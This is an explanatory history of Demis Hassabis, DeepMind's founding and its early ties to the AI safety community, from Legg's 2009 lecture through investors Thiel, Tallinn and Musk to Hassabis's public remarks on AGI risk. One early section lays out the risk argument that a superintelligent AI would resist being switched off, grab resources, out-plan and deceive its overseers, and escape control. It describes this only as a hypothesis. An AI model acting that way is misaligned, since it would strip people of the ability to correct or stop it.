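# Demis Hassabis and the AI safety community, 2010 to 2017

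## Who was Demis Hassabis, and how did he meet the AI safety community?

Demis Hassabis (born 1976) is a British computer scientist and neuroscientist who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict the structures of proteins. He ran the lab until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

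From about 2000, a few researchers, writers and funders argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and worked to prevent it. They were concerned about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. This AI safety community, or risk community, was still tiny in 2010. DeepMind's founders knew some of its leading members before the company formally existed, and one founder shared their fears outright. It is less clear whether these relationships shaped what DeepMind built or only provided money and good conversation.

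### Hassabis before DeepMind

Hassabis grew up in north London, where his father ran a toy shop and his mother worked in a department store. He took up chess at four and by 13 was second in the world for his age, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the magazine 1843. He finished school two years early and at 17 programmed Theme Park, a game about running an amusement park, which sold 15 million copies. After a computer science degree at Cambridge, he started a games company, Elixir Studios, in 1998. Its main project was Republic: The Revolution, a political simulation. He first imagined it as a whole country with about a million individual citizens, but the version released in 2003 had a single city and got lukewarm reviews. Hassabis closed the studio in April 2005.

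He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL). His best-known finding was that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences, which suggests that memory and imagination rely on some of the same brain processes. The journal Science named it one of the ten breakthroughs of 2007, according to his short biography on the website Edge, but a team of Australian researchers challenged it in 2018. The doctorate was preparation for a career in AI. Charles Matthews, who taught him the board game Go at Cambridge, told Hodson that at 20 Hassabis already thought certain things had to be in place before he could enter the field at the level he wanted.

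His two co-founders were Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg. Suleyman was a family friend who had left Oxford without a degree, helped to start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. Legg was a New Zealander with a doctorate in the mathematics of intelligent machines. Hassabis met him at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, where both held research posts. Of the three, Legg was the one who already knew people worried about AI, which he called his "number one risk for this century" in 2011.

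### The risk community and its argument

Two organisations mattered most in 2010. One was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and prolific blogger, had helped to found it in 2000. In 2010 Michael Vassar led it, and Anna Salamon was one of its researchers. It held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, with money from the investor Peter Thiel. Futurists use "the Singularity" to mean the moment when machines begin improving themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what comes next. The other organisation was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005 to study threats to humanity as a whole.

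Their members differed on plenty of things, but the core argument was common property and runs roughly like this:

1. People will probably be able to build superintelligence, a machine far more capable than they are at nearly every intellectual task. Brains are physical systems, so nothing known rules it out, and a machine good at AI research could help to design its own successor.
2. The machine will pursue the goal its builders actually gave it, which may not be the goal they had in mind. Greater intelligence doesn't repair the mistake. It makes the machine better at reaching the wrong target.
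3. Almost any goal gives a machine reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, because both help with the goal. Bostrom's stock example is a machine whose task is to make paperclips, and which does away with people because they are in the way.
4. By the time anyone notices, the machine can out-plan the people trying to correct it, and can hide what it is doing. Control is lost.

The second step is the one newcomers tend to resist, since clever people seem on the whole to be no worse than others, and one might expect the same of clever machines. Legg's own work shows why the risk community disagreed. With his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, he had proposed a formal measure of the intelligence of an agent $\pi$:

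$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more. An agent scores well by collecting reward in many different environments. The formula puts no condition on what the reward is for, so if this is a fair definition of intelligence, a very intelligent agent could have a dreadful purpose.

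Even friends disagreed about how fast the fourth step would happen. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument the two began on a shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was likely, meaning a jump from modest to superhuman ability within days, weeks or months, too fast to correct mistakes. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and an associate of the Oxford institute, expected progress to spread across many firms, with no single project getting far ahead. The Singularity Institute's public case was closer to Yudkowsky's view. Khan's *Singularity Summit 2009* summarized Salamon's talk at the 2009 Summit as two claims, that AGI will come fast if it comes, and that it will be beyond our comprehension.

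The Singularity Institute's answer to the danger was "Friendly AI", a theory of how to build a machine that stays safe however capable it becomes. It held that researchers should have this theory before they build the machine. Bostrom later went further on policy. In his paper *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) summarises Bostrom's 2014 book as arguing that governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps restrict it to a small set of approved researchers. A start-up whose whole aim was to build AGI was hard to reconcile with either view. Its founders needed some reason to think that building AGI could come before such safeguards, or at least alongside them.

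### Legg's lecture of 2009

Most of the detail about how Hassabis met these people comes from two writers working long afterwards. Hodson spoke to 25 sources, most of them anonymous, but Hassabis refused to see him. Sebastian Mallaby had long access to Hassabis for his biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), and so risked adopting Hassabis's view of events. A few blog posts and one interview survive from 2009 and 2010. They contain little detail, but they predate DeepMind's fame and so weren't shaped by it.

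In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that a lecture by Legg was "the 2009 speech that caused the foundation of DeepMind". As Mallaby describes the video, Legg explains that algorithms, data and computers are all improving and that superintelligence will arrive in 2030. Legg then says, smiling, that it will be threatening and may do things people can't control. When someone in the audience objects that he has offered no antidote, Legg turns round, repeats the question ("How do we stop it?") and giggles. Mallaby takes the laughter as a natural response to the absurd thought of everyone dying, not as a sign that Legg didn't mean it.

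The most likely candidate is a talk that Legg gave on 31 October 2009 at Birkbeck College, a short walk from UCL. David Wood, a London futurist who chaired the meeting, had advertised it two weeks earlier as free and open to all (Wood, 2009, *Machine super intelligence*). About 50 people came. Two days after the talk, Wood wrote it up in enough detail for readers to follow the reasoning (Wood, 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*).

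On his 43rd and last slide, Legg made three assumptions about the early 2020s. Desktop computers would run at a petaflop, a million billion calculations a second. Researchers would have powerful algorithms to explain and replicate "deep belief networks", an early kind of many-layered neural network. And neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain does reinforcement learning, which in a machine means training a program by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as it can. From these he concluded that many groups would be working on brain-like designs for AGI, and that the promising ones would get time on supercomputers about a thousand times faster than the desktops. An almost human-level program might then become superintelligent rather suddenly. He also predicted that no practical theory of Friendly AI would exist by then. He called this combination the Halloween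 Scenario.

Wood saw two possible responses and liked neither. Moving the world's AI researchers to Friendly AI looked very hard because they worked independently in many countries, and simply hoping that AGI would take longer struck him as reckless. A reader, Dirk Bruere, commented that Friendly AI could probably be worked out only once people understood AGI, which was "possibly too late". This is close to the central disagreement between the risk community and a company like DeepMind, because building early is reckless if safety theory can come first, but a careful builder can defend it if the theory has to wait for something to study.

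This was probably the lecture Mallaby means. The year, the video and the missing antidote all match. The date of 2030 doesn't fit well with a slide about the early 2020s, though a biographer recalling a film in conversation could easily round it. But Mallaby may mean a different talk. In a blog post at the end of the year, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) mentioned that he had recently given a talk on the singularity at the Gatsby Unit. Hassabis belonged to that unit and would almost certainly have heard about the talk, whereas Wood does not mention him at Birkbeck.

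In the same post, Legg gave 2025 as the single most likely year for roughly human-level AGI, with an average of 2028 and a 90% probability that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, who wrote on AI risk for the Singularity Institute, asked in the comments how he could be so confident, and pointed out that the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum disagreed strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right." Although he was about to found an AGI company, he apparently would have preferred AGI to arrive later than he expected.

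The written record from 2009 leaves no doubt that Legg feared AGI, but it has nothing comparable from Hassabis. Mallaby writes that the two bonded because Legg had reached by theory a conclusion Hassabis had already sensed, that AGI was possible and the stakes were enormous. That may well be right, but it is a recollection from after DeepMind's success. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone respectable admitted to believing in AGI, so two believers in the same building would have found each other even without a shared fear. Legg told one commenter that most AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank".

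### What Hassabis proposed at the 2010 Singularity Summit

Hassabis gave his talk at the Summit in San Francisco on 14 August 2010. Two days earlier, The Kurzweil Library published an interview with him, *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), which remains the best guide in his own words to what he meant to propose. He wanted to find the algorithms the brain uses to solve problems and write them into software, but was less interested in how neurons physically carry them out, because silicon is a different material with different limits. He singled out the step from perception to concepts as a problem, because no existing program could look at images and arrive at an abstract idea such as what a city is. He thought projects that tried to copy the brain's wiring in detail were at least 50 years from producing AGI.

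Hodson describes the talk in similar terms. Hassabis told the audience that researchers had so far taken two approaches. Some had tried to write down all the rules of thought by hand, which had failed because the mind is too subtle for it. Others were trying to reproduce the brain's physical networks, which he compared to working out how Microsoft Excel functions by examining a computer's transistors. He proposed a middle way, which was to study the brain at the level of its software. Brain scanning had begun to make this feasible. As an example, he said that the brain seems to replay experiences during sleep and draw general principles from them, and that AI researchers should build systems that do the same. DeepMind later used replay of stored experience in the program that learned to play Atari games. The first slide showed a blue swirl and the word DeepMind, which Hodson calls the company's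 first public appearance.

Neither account mentions danger. Hodson's article is about who controls a potentially dangerous technology, so a warning from the founder at the company's debut would have been hard for him to leave out, though a magazine writer's summary isn't proof that Hassabis said nothing. In the interview, Hassabis talked about vision systems and neuroscience, even though he was about to address the risk community's own conference, where the audience would have welcomed the subject of danger. Yudkowsky and Legg spoke at the same Summit, according to the LessWrong forum's *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), which gives the title of Legg's talk as "Universal measures of intelligence".

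### Thiel, Yudkowsky and Tallinn

He also went there to meet Thiel. London investors had shown little interest in AGI. According to a passage from the biography that Ferriss read out, the closest Hassabis had come to a real backer was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who thought of AGI as "finding God's algorithm". Thiel was a billionaire who already took the idea seriously. Hodson reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit, that the lecture was an "alibi", and that he needed a minute with Thiel.

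The account of Yudkowsky's part comes from Mallaby. According to a *Book Review* of the biography in the newsletter Millicosm, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. If so, the best-known critic of building AGI without a safety theory helped get funding for what became the leading attempt to build it. Hodson doesn't mention Yudkowsky's introduction. The two versions can both be true, since someone could spend a year seeking an invitation and still need an introduction. No document from 2010 settles the question, and retelling may have made the story more ironic than the events were.

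By Hodson's figures, Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, and Hodson reports no safety condition on the money. Thiel did associate with the risk community. At the 2009 Summit he sat on a panel with Yudkowsky, chaired by Vassar, and The New Atlantis's live blog quoted him as saying that once he learned of the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". But according to Hodson, he also told that Summit that a robot uprising was not his biggest fear for the future. He worried that the Singularity would take too long, and that economies would decline without new technology. That worry gave him a reason to want DeepMind to move quickly, so his investment should not be read as the risk community buying a say in the company.

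Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, invested in DeepMind because he thought the technology was a threat. Some accounts wrongly call him one of its original funders. But in a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that he had no part in the first round, that his fund joined the second and third, and that it ended up with about 1% of the company. Elon Musk also bought a small stake before the sale to Google. Tallinn's biography at the Future of Life Institute, a risk organisation that he later co-founded, describes him as a former "investor director" of DeepMind, which means he sat on the board on the investors' behalf.

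Tallinn stated his aim much later, in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), after he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. He wanted his investments to "displace money that doesn't care". The idea is that a young company has room for only so many investors, so each careful one keeps out an indifferent one and gains a chance to influence the company. This works only if the company has more willing investors than it needs. DeepMind struggled to find any early on, so some of the money from people who feared AGI probably just made AGI research possible sooner. The careful investor must also be able to change something once inside. A holder of 1% can't outvote the other shareholders, and a single director can argue and ask to see things but normally can't stop a project alone. By 2023 Tallinn thought he had failed, according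 to the Semafor article's headline.

### "Never part of the Singularity crowd"

Mallaby concludes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that AGI would be safest as a singleton, with one careful group building it before anyone else. Both claims fit the surviving evidence from the time. Legg wrote about dates for AGI and argued with Shulman in his comments, while Hassabis did nothing similar in public. His stated reasons for wanting AGI were scientific. He told the Observer newspaper that he hoped it would master "cancer, climate change, energy, genomics, macro-economics [and] financial systems", and he told Mallaby that reading scientific papers was a kind of religious search for him. But he agreed with the Singularity Institute that AGI was coming and would matter more than any other invention, a view that set the institute apart from nearly all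 academic computer scientists in 2010.

Agreement of that sort commits a person to little. Someone who believes that AGI will be enormously powerful has a reason for caution and an equally good reason to build it first. It is therefore more useful to look for constraints, meaning things DeepMind gave up, delayed or altered because of the risk argument, or bodies with the power to make it do so. A paper held back for fear of misuse would count, even if nobody outside DeepMind had asked for that. An oversight board would count if it could block a decision against the wishes of DeepMind or Google, even if it never had cause to. A speech about extinction, a friendship with Yudkowsky or a safety-minded shareholder with 1% would not.

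The words "because of" matter in that definition because a company may give safety as the reason for a choice it made for other motives. It may keep research secret to protect its lead, or seek independence from its owner because its founders like to run their own affairs. A choice is weak evidence of constraint if a commercial motive would have produced it anyway. The evidence is stronger if DeepMind gave up money, time, staff or control and had no other evident reason to do so.

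## What did Hassabis say in public about the risk from AGI?

Before 2018, Hassabis spoke only briefly in public about the dangers of AGI. He stated his position most clearly in February 2016, when he told an audience at Oxford that human-level AGI was decades away but that people should start debating it now (Hassabis, 2016). That position can be a serious argument for early work on safety, but it can also be a convenient reason to put off any promise that would require DeepMind to give something up.

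In DeepMind's first few years, Hassabis had little occasion to speak publicly about the risk from AGI, because the company avoided publicity. Mike Wooldridge, the computer scientist who introduced Hassabis at Oxford, recalled that DeepMind had worked for years in "stealth mode or something like it" until its sale to Google in 2014 put it on the front pages.

### Atari, Oxford and Seoul

By the end of 2014, the risk from AI was widely discussed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out that summer, Musk had compared building AI to summoning a demon, and the physicist Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. In December, Hassabis said in an MIT Technology Review profile, *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014), that AI had "huge potential to be amazing for humanity" and would speed up work on disease.

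Hassabis also said in the profile that people at Google needed to be "cognizant of" the possible downsides of advanced AI, in a passage that 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reprinted. He then laughed and said, "We're still playing Atari games currently," before adding, "But we are on the first rungs of the ladder." The magazine's writer took the planned ethics board as a strong sign that Hassabis expected rapid progress.

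The joke works because the Atari program looked harmless. As Hassabis described it at Oxford, the program received the raw pixels of the screen, about 30,000 numbers per frame, and had to maximise the score without being told the rules or which object it controlled. After a day of training it played Space Invaders better than any human. But he also told the audience that reinforcement learning would be enough for human-level intelligence if researchers could make it work perfectly, because human brains learn that way too. He thought the method behind the Atari player could lead, with a great deal of further work, to AGI.

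The Oxford talk was the Strachey Lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future*, which Hassabis gave in the Sheldonian Theatre on 24 February 2016. Near the end he offered "a word about ethics". He said that people had to use AI ethically and responsibly, as with any powerful technology, and that although human-level AGI was decades away, "we should start the debate now". This passage takes up about twelve seconds of a recorded lecture of more than fifty minutes. He then moved on to what AI might reveal about dreaming and consciousness.

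Two weeks later he was in Seoul, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo was playing the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The morning after AlphaGo's first win, he gave a long interview to Sam Byford of The Verge (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*). Byford asked what he expected of humans, robots and AIs in the far future, and remarked that people's minds go to "pretty wild sci-fi places". Hassabis said he was most excited about science. He imagined AI research assistants that would do the drudgery, and hoped that an AI might one day help find a new particle.

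The danger of AGI didn't come up when Byford interviewed Hassabis in Seoul. Byford didn't ask about it directly, so this is weak evidence of what Hassabis believed. But Hassabis didn't raise the subject himself, even though a Google representative had just told him that more than 3,300 articles about him had appeared in Korean overnight.

He returned to the benefits in April 2017, in a *Financial Times* essay called "The mind in the machine". It opens with climate change, macroeconomics and Alzheimer's disease, problems so complex that even the best scientists struggle to master them. This argument changed less than anything else he said in these years. He had already made it at Oxford, where he doubted that even someone like Einstein could master such a system in one lifetime and still have time to innovate.

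### The Rustat Conference

Hassabis also met the risk community at a one-day conference on machine superintelligence at Jesus College, Cambridge, one of the college's regular Rustat Conferences. The college's *Machine superintelligence and humanity* lists Tallinn as an attendee too and dates the event to 2 June, without a year. The programme, CSER's *Machine Superintelligence & Humanity*, lists the philosopher Huw Price as academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cambridge announced only in December 2015. The conference therefore took place in 2016 at the earliest, and 2016 is the most likely year, though 2017 is possible.

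Tallinn, Price and the astronomer Martin Rees had founded CSER, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which co-organised and co-sponsored the conference. The introductory talks included one on "AGI and Existential Risk" by John Naughton, a professor of the public understanding of technology. Hassabis spoke in the next session, on creativity and imagination in humans and machines. Price chaired the afternoon session on ethics, regulation and governance, with two other speakers.

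This may not mean much. The organisers had an obvious reason to put him there, given his work in neuroscience, and he may well have spoken from the audience in the other discussions. Those discussions covered serious risks. *Machine Superintelligence and Humanity*, a notice of the conference report from Jesus College, Cambridge, mentions a debate over who is responsible if an intelligent machine acts destructively. It also quotes Price on a "tipping point" at which intelligence escapes its biological limits, with consequences that might be irreversible.

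Hassabis was also willing to appear in public with people who took the risk of human extinction seriously. He joined Price on a panel at the Cambridge Alumni Festival, which CSER helped to organise (CSER's *A Conversation on the Future of Intelligence*). The panel discussed whether our children would share the planet with non-biological intelligences.

### Misuse, control and public alarm

At Oxford, Hassabis treated the danger of AI as a question of how people use it, which implies that AI is a neutral tool. A call for responsible use leaves out what the risk community saw as the hardest part of the problem, which was giving the machine the right goal.

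Hassabis did mention the control problem in March 2018, at a screening of a documentary about AlphaGo. The Express Tribune's *DeepMind boss admits 'risks' of AI amidst benefits* (2018), an AFP story, reports that he still said the risks depend on how people use AI, but also listed open questions about "how to control these systems, what values we want in them". He almost certainly knew of the control problem before 2016, since Legg had lectured on it in 2009. He had probably become more willing to talk about it in front of journalists.

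His view of the public alarm is less clear. In the 2014 profile he laughed but didn't dismiss the worry, and the ethics board gave nervous readers some reassurance. The writer at 9to5Google found it "chilling" that so many clever people were afraid of AI, and "slightly reassuring" that Google was thinking about it. When Hassabis discussed ethics at Oxford, he did not name Musk or Hawking.

Hassabis met Hawking in person to discuss the future of AI. The evidence for the meeting is decent, but it comes only from Hassabis, who described it, including Hawking's parting message, on his own company's podcast (Google DeepMind's *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*). He took Hawking seriously enough to talk to him, but we can't infer from this whether he thought Hawking's public warnings did harm or good.

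### Two readings of "decades away"

"Decades" means at least two, so in February 2016 Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was publicly forecasting human-level AGI in 2036 or later. That is much later than the forecast his co-founder Legg, the company's chief scientist, had published in 2009, before they started DeepMind, which centred on the 2020s. The two may have disagreed, or Legg may have changed his mind.

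Hassabis had also just seen AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015, about a decade before many experts thought a program could beat a professional. That was some reason to shorten other forecasts, but Hassabis gave technical reasons for patience. He thought deep learning would need reinforcement learning, memory and other advances before it reached full intelligence, and he pointed out that assistants like Siri failed as soon as a conversation left their prepared templates.

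A later remark suggests that Hassabis was sincere when he said AGI was decades away. In a 2026 conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) introduced and published, he said that probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years had been how well transformers, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, learned language from the internet alone. Before that surprise, he could honestly have expected AGI to take a long time. The forecast was also convenient for DeepMind, because a company that says AGI is decades away doesn't frighten its owner or the public.

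If Hassabis meant what he said, the case for starting early was that nobody knew how long it would take to work out how to control AGI. If AGI were to arrive in 2040 and the safety work needed 25 years, researchers had to begin in 2015, and if the work needed 40 years, they were already late. A distant date would have been a reason to wait only if they had known the work would be quick. On this reading, Hassabis was telling a mainstream scientific audience what the risk community had long wanted it to hear.

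Hassabis's use of the word "debate" can be read with suspicion, because a debate binds nobody. He didn't say what result would lead DeepMind to withhold a paper, slow a project or let outsiders inspect its work, and he set no date for deciding. He could be specific about the future when he wanted to be. In Seoul he told Byford that phone assistants would show subtle improvements within two to three years and a big step change in perhaps four or five. But when he put DeepMind on the first rungs of a ladder in 2014, he wasn't that specific, and he didn't say at which rung anything would have to change.

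This second reading fits his words better, though it may be unfair to his intentions. Lectures and interviews are poor places to make detailed commitments, and he was pursuing the ethics board with Google at the same time. But if he really expected decades of warning, that was the best time to commit DeepMind to slowing down, because such a promise requires the least sacrifice when few rivals are close behind. He told the Oxford audience that his group of about 200 researchers and engineers was probably among the largest in the world working on the problem.

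### What he said in 2025 and 2026

Hassabis had long said that AGI was at least five to ten years away, but he shortened that forecast twice in 2026, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese report on his interview with The Wall Street Journal.

| When he spoke | His forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | "decades away" | 2036 or later |
| Early 2026 | three to five years | 2029 to 2031 |
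| Stanford conversation, published June 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

Hassabis kept his standard for AGI high. In February 2026 he proposed a test that few people would pass, in which an AI would receive only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and would have to work out Einstein's 1905 discoveries by itself.

Hassabis's shorter forecast for AGI made him somewhat keener on rules, as it should have if he had left them until later because AGI was distant. In July 2026 he called for "urgent action" in a "precious window before AGI arrives" (TechRadar, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*). The same month he proposed a US-led standards body that would vet the most advanced models before release and slow the industry if needed (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier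 AI*). The proposal, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, went much further than anything he said in 2014 or 2016.

But in the October interview, as 程 relates it, he said that regulating something people don't yet understand is simply wrong, and that bad regulation does more harm than none. The two positions can be reconciled, since a standing body that keeps revising its tests might avoid the problem he saw with fixed laws when he complained at Stanford that a rule written two years earlier would already be "ancient history". Even so, a supporter of binding law could fairly ask when one should be written, if no law seemed urgent while AGI was decades away and the science is too unsettled when AGI is two or three years away.

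His attitude to public fear has changed less. He told the Stanford audience that the public is "right to be concerned" and that some of his peers speak with far too much certainty, perhaps partly to raise money. He proposed curing diseases and letting people see the benefits, which is similar to the answer he gave in Seoul.

His largest addition is the race between developers. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025 he said that competition makes the technology harder to keep safe and that rules must be international (Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*). At Stanford he described a "race to the bottom" that is a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if nobody defected. A lab that takes longer to make its model safe falls behind one that simply releases it. He said that if he had a magic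 wand, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva, even if that delayed it by ten years.

At Oxford in 2016 Hassabis had compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme. He probably meant its scale and ambition, but Apollo was one country's effort to beat another to the Moon, whereas CERN's member states share the work and the results. In 2026 McDowell published a recollection that Hassabis had been "very worried" about a race 10 and 15 years earlier. If he was, he didn't say so in the 2014 profile, the Oxford remarks on ethics or the Seoul interview, and evidence of the worry would have to come from what he was telling people privately.

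## What did Hassabis tell Elon Musk about AI?

In 2012 Hassabis had lunch with Elon Musk at SpaceX's headquarters and warned him that superintelligent machines might destroy humanity. Musk had been explaining his plan to settle Mars as a refuge from catastrophe on Earth, and by most accounts Hassabis answered that the machines could follow people there. Musk soon invested in DeepMind. He later tried to stop Google from buying it, and from 2014 he warned the public that AI could be deadly. The lunch is better evidence of Hassabis's private worry than anything he said in public talks in those years, but he also needed money for his company, and Musk was a potential investor.

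### Why Mars would not help

Hassabis and Musk met at a conference held by Thiel's investment fund, which had backed both SpaceX and DeepMind, according to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI race (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Hassabis then got a tour of the SpaceX rocket factory, and afterwards the two men ate in the cafeteria, with rocket hulls hanging overhead.

Musk argued for settling Mars as a kind of insurance, since a second settled planet would protect humanity from any disaster that struck only one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each planet has a 10% chance of losing its people over some period. If the disasters are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But if a single cause would reach both planets, the chance of losing both stays at 10% and the second planet adds no protection.

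In his reply, Hassabis counted AI among the disasters that could reach both Earth and Mars. An asteroid that hit Earth would spare people on Mars, but a superintelligent machine with a reason to remove people could build a rocket and follow them. This is a brief version of the risk community's argument. If the accounts of the lunch are right, Hassabis already understood in 2012 that the machine itself could be the danger, though at Oxford four years later he spoke only of using AI responsibly.

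### How the published versions differ

The main accounts appeared between 2017 and 2026, so even the earliest came about five years after the lunch. Maureen Dowd wrote about Musk's fears for Vanity Fair in 2017, and AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017) summarised what Musk had told the magazine about DeepMind and Mars, but not the exchange with Hassabis. Musk's biographer Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, quotes Hassabis on the visit, then narrates the exchange in his own words. Metz and colleagues interviewed more than 80 people and quote Hassabis elsewhere in their article, but they give no source for this conversation. Mallaby told the story in 2026 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*.

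| Account | Likely source | Musk's case for Mars | Hassabis's reply | What Musk did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanity Fair (2017), as AI Business reported it | Musk | A refuge if AI goes rogue | Not in the summary | Bought shares to follow AI's progress |
| Isaacson (2023) | Hassabis, perhaps also Musk | War, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation | Add AI to the list of threats | Said nothing for almost a minute, then invested |
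| Metz and colleagues (2023) | Not named | Overpopulation and other dangers | The plan works if the machines don't follow | Was speechless, and soon invested |
| Mallaby (2026), at the Council on Foreign Relations | Probably Hassabis | The most important project in science | His AI could build its own rocket and follow | Fell silent, then said he wanted to do AI too |

The three full versions agree that Musk talked about Mars, that Hassabis brought up AI and that Musk went quiet. But they may not be independent, because Hassabis could be the source for all three. Isaacson quotes him, Metz and colleagues evidently spoke to him, and Mallaby had long access to him. Musk has confirmed why he invested, but none of these accounts quotes him on what Hassabis said.

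Hassabis's account of the order of events isn't fully reliable, either. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he said that OpenAI's founders had watched AlphaGo's famous match and "wanted a piece of that action", but they founded OpenAI in late 2015, a few months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

The versions differ most on Hassabis's reply. In Isaacson's version, he tells Musk to add AI to his list of threats, which by itself is another reason to go to Mars. In the other two, he says the machines can follow people there, which suggests Mars won't help. Hassabis may well have said both, since the second point only makes sense if the machines are dangerous. If he did, Musk accepted only the first, because in 2017 he was still giving rogue AI as a reason to settle Mars.

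It is also unclear how new the idea was to Musk. Metz and colleagues write that he hadn't thought about that particular danger. Hassabis remembers it much the same way, though he is guessing at what Musk had thought. Fanatical Futurist (2025) quotes him as saying of Musk, "I don't think he'd thought much about AI at that point." Musk's silence doesn't settle it, because he may have been thinking rather than shocked. Isaacson describes him habitually lapsing into long silences, which one of his executives called "batch processing".

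Mallaby's version also merges the lunch and Musk's attempt to buy the company, which were more than a year apart. Musk goes straight from silence to the bid, with no investment in between. Mallaby was answering questions in front of an audience, so he was probably just shortening the story, but the shortened version makes Musk look more grasping and less worried than he does in Isaacson's.

### Musk's investment

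Isaacson says that Musk promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay based on the biography and a documentary, gives the same figure. Musk's investment was more than twice Thiel's first, but it didn't make him the dominant investor. In 2013 DeepMind raised another $25 million, of which $13.6 million came from Solina Chau, who represented the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing.

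In the Vanity Fair interview, as quoted by AI Business, Musk explained that his stake in DeepMind gave him "more visibility into the rate at which things were improving", which he thought was much faster than people realised. This explanation is more believable because, according to Metz and colleagues, he broke an informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run when he invested in DeepMind. He would have had less reason to break it if he only wanted a profit.

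The investment let Musk watch DeepMind, but no account mentions a condition on the money, a board seat or a right to object to anything the company built. When Google bought DeepMind, Musk made a profit but had no say. He had learned how fast the field was moving, and he could use that knowledge to warn other people.

### The attempt to buy DeepMind

Musk may have helped bring about the sale he later opposed. Isaacson writes that a few weeks after the lunch, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, at whose house Musk often stayed. Metz and colleagues instead trace Page's interest to a demonstration of the Atari program. Both accounts could be true, since Page could have heard about the company from Musk and then wanted to see what it had made.

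At the end of 2013, Musk learned that Google was about to buy DeepMind. He and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and spoke to Hassabis on Skype for an hour. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him, according to Isaacson. Mallaby dates the bid to early 2014. Google announced the purchase that January, so the effort probably took a few weeks around the turn of the year.

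Isaacson and Mallaby also disagree about Musk's motive. Isaacson presents the bid as an attempt to keep AI away from a man who dismissed its dangers. Mallaby attributed it to a "will to win", and told his audience that Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century. In the biography he writes that Musk was "allegedly" trying to safeguard DeepMind for humanity. Musk could have had both motives, and buying DeepMind would have served both. An offer to put DeepMind under someone else would be clearer evidence of his motive, but none of the accounts mentions one.

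Mallaby says Hassabis rejected Musk's offer because Musk had no serious computing power at the time. Hassabis gave a similar reason in 2026, when he told Fortune that he cared about the mission and not the money, and that he thought Google would speed up progress towards AGI, "mostly" because of its enormous computing power. Huxiu adds that he was tired of raising money repeatedly and having to prove DeepMind's worth to investors each time. Musk and Nosek were still looking for the money when they called him, so their offer was likely to involve more of this fundraising.

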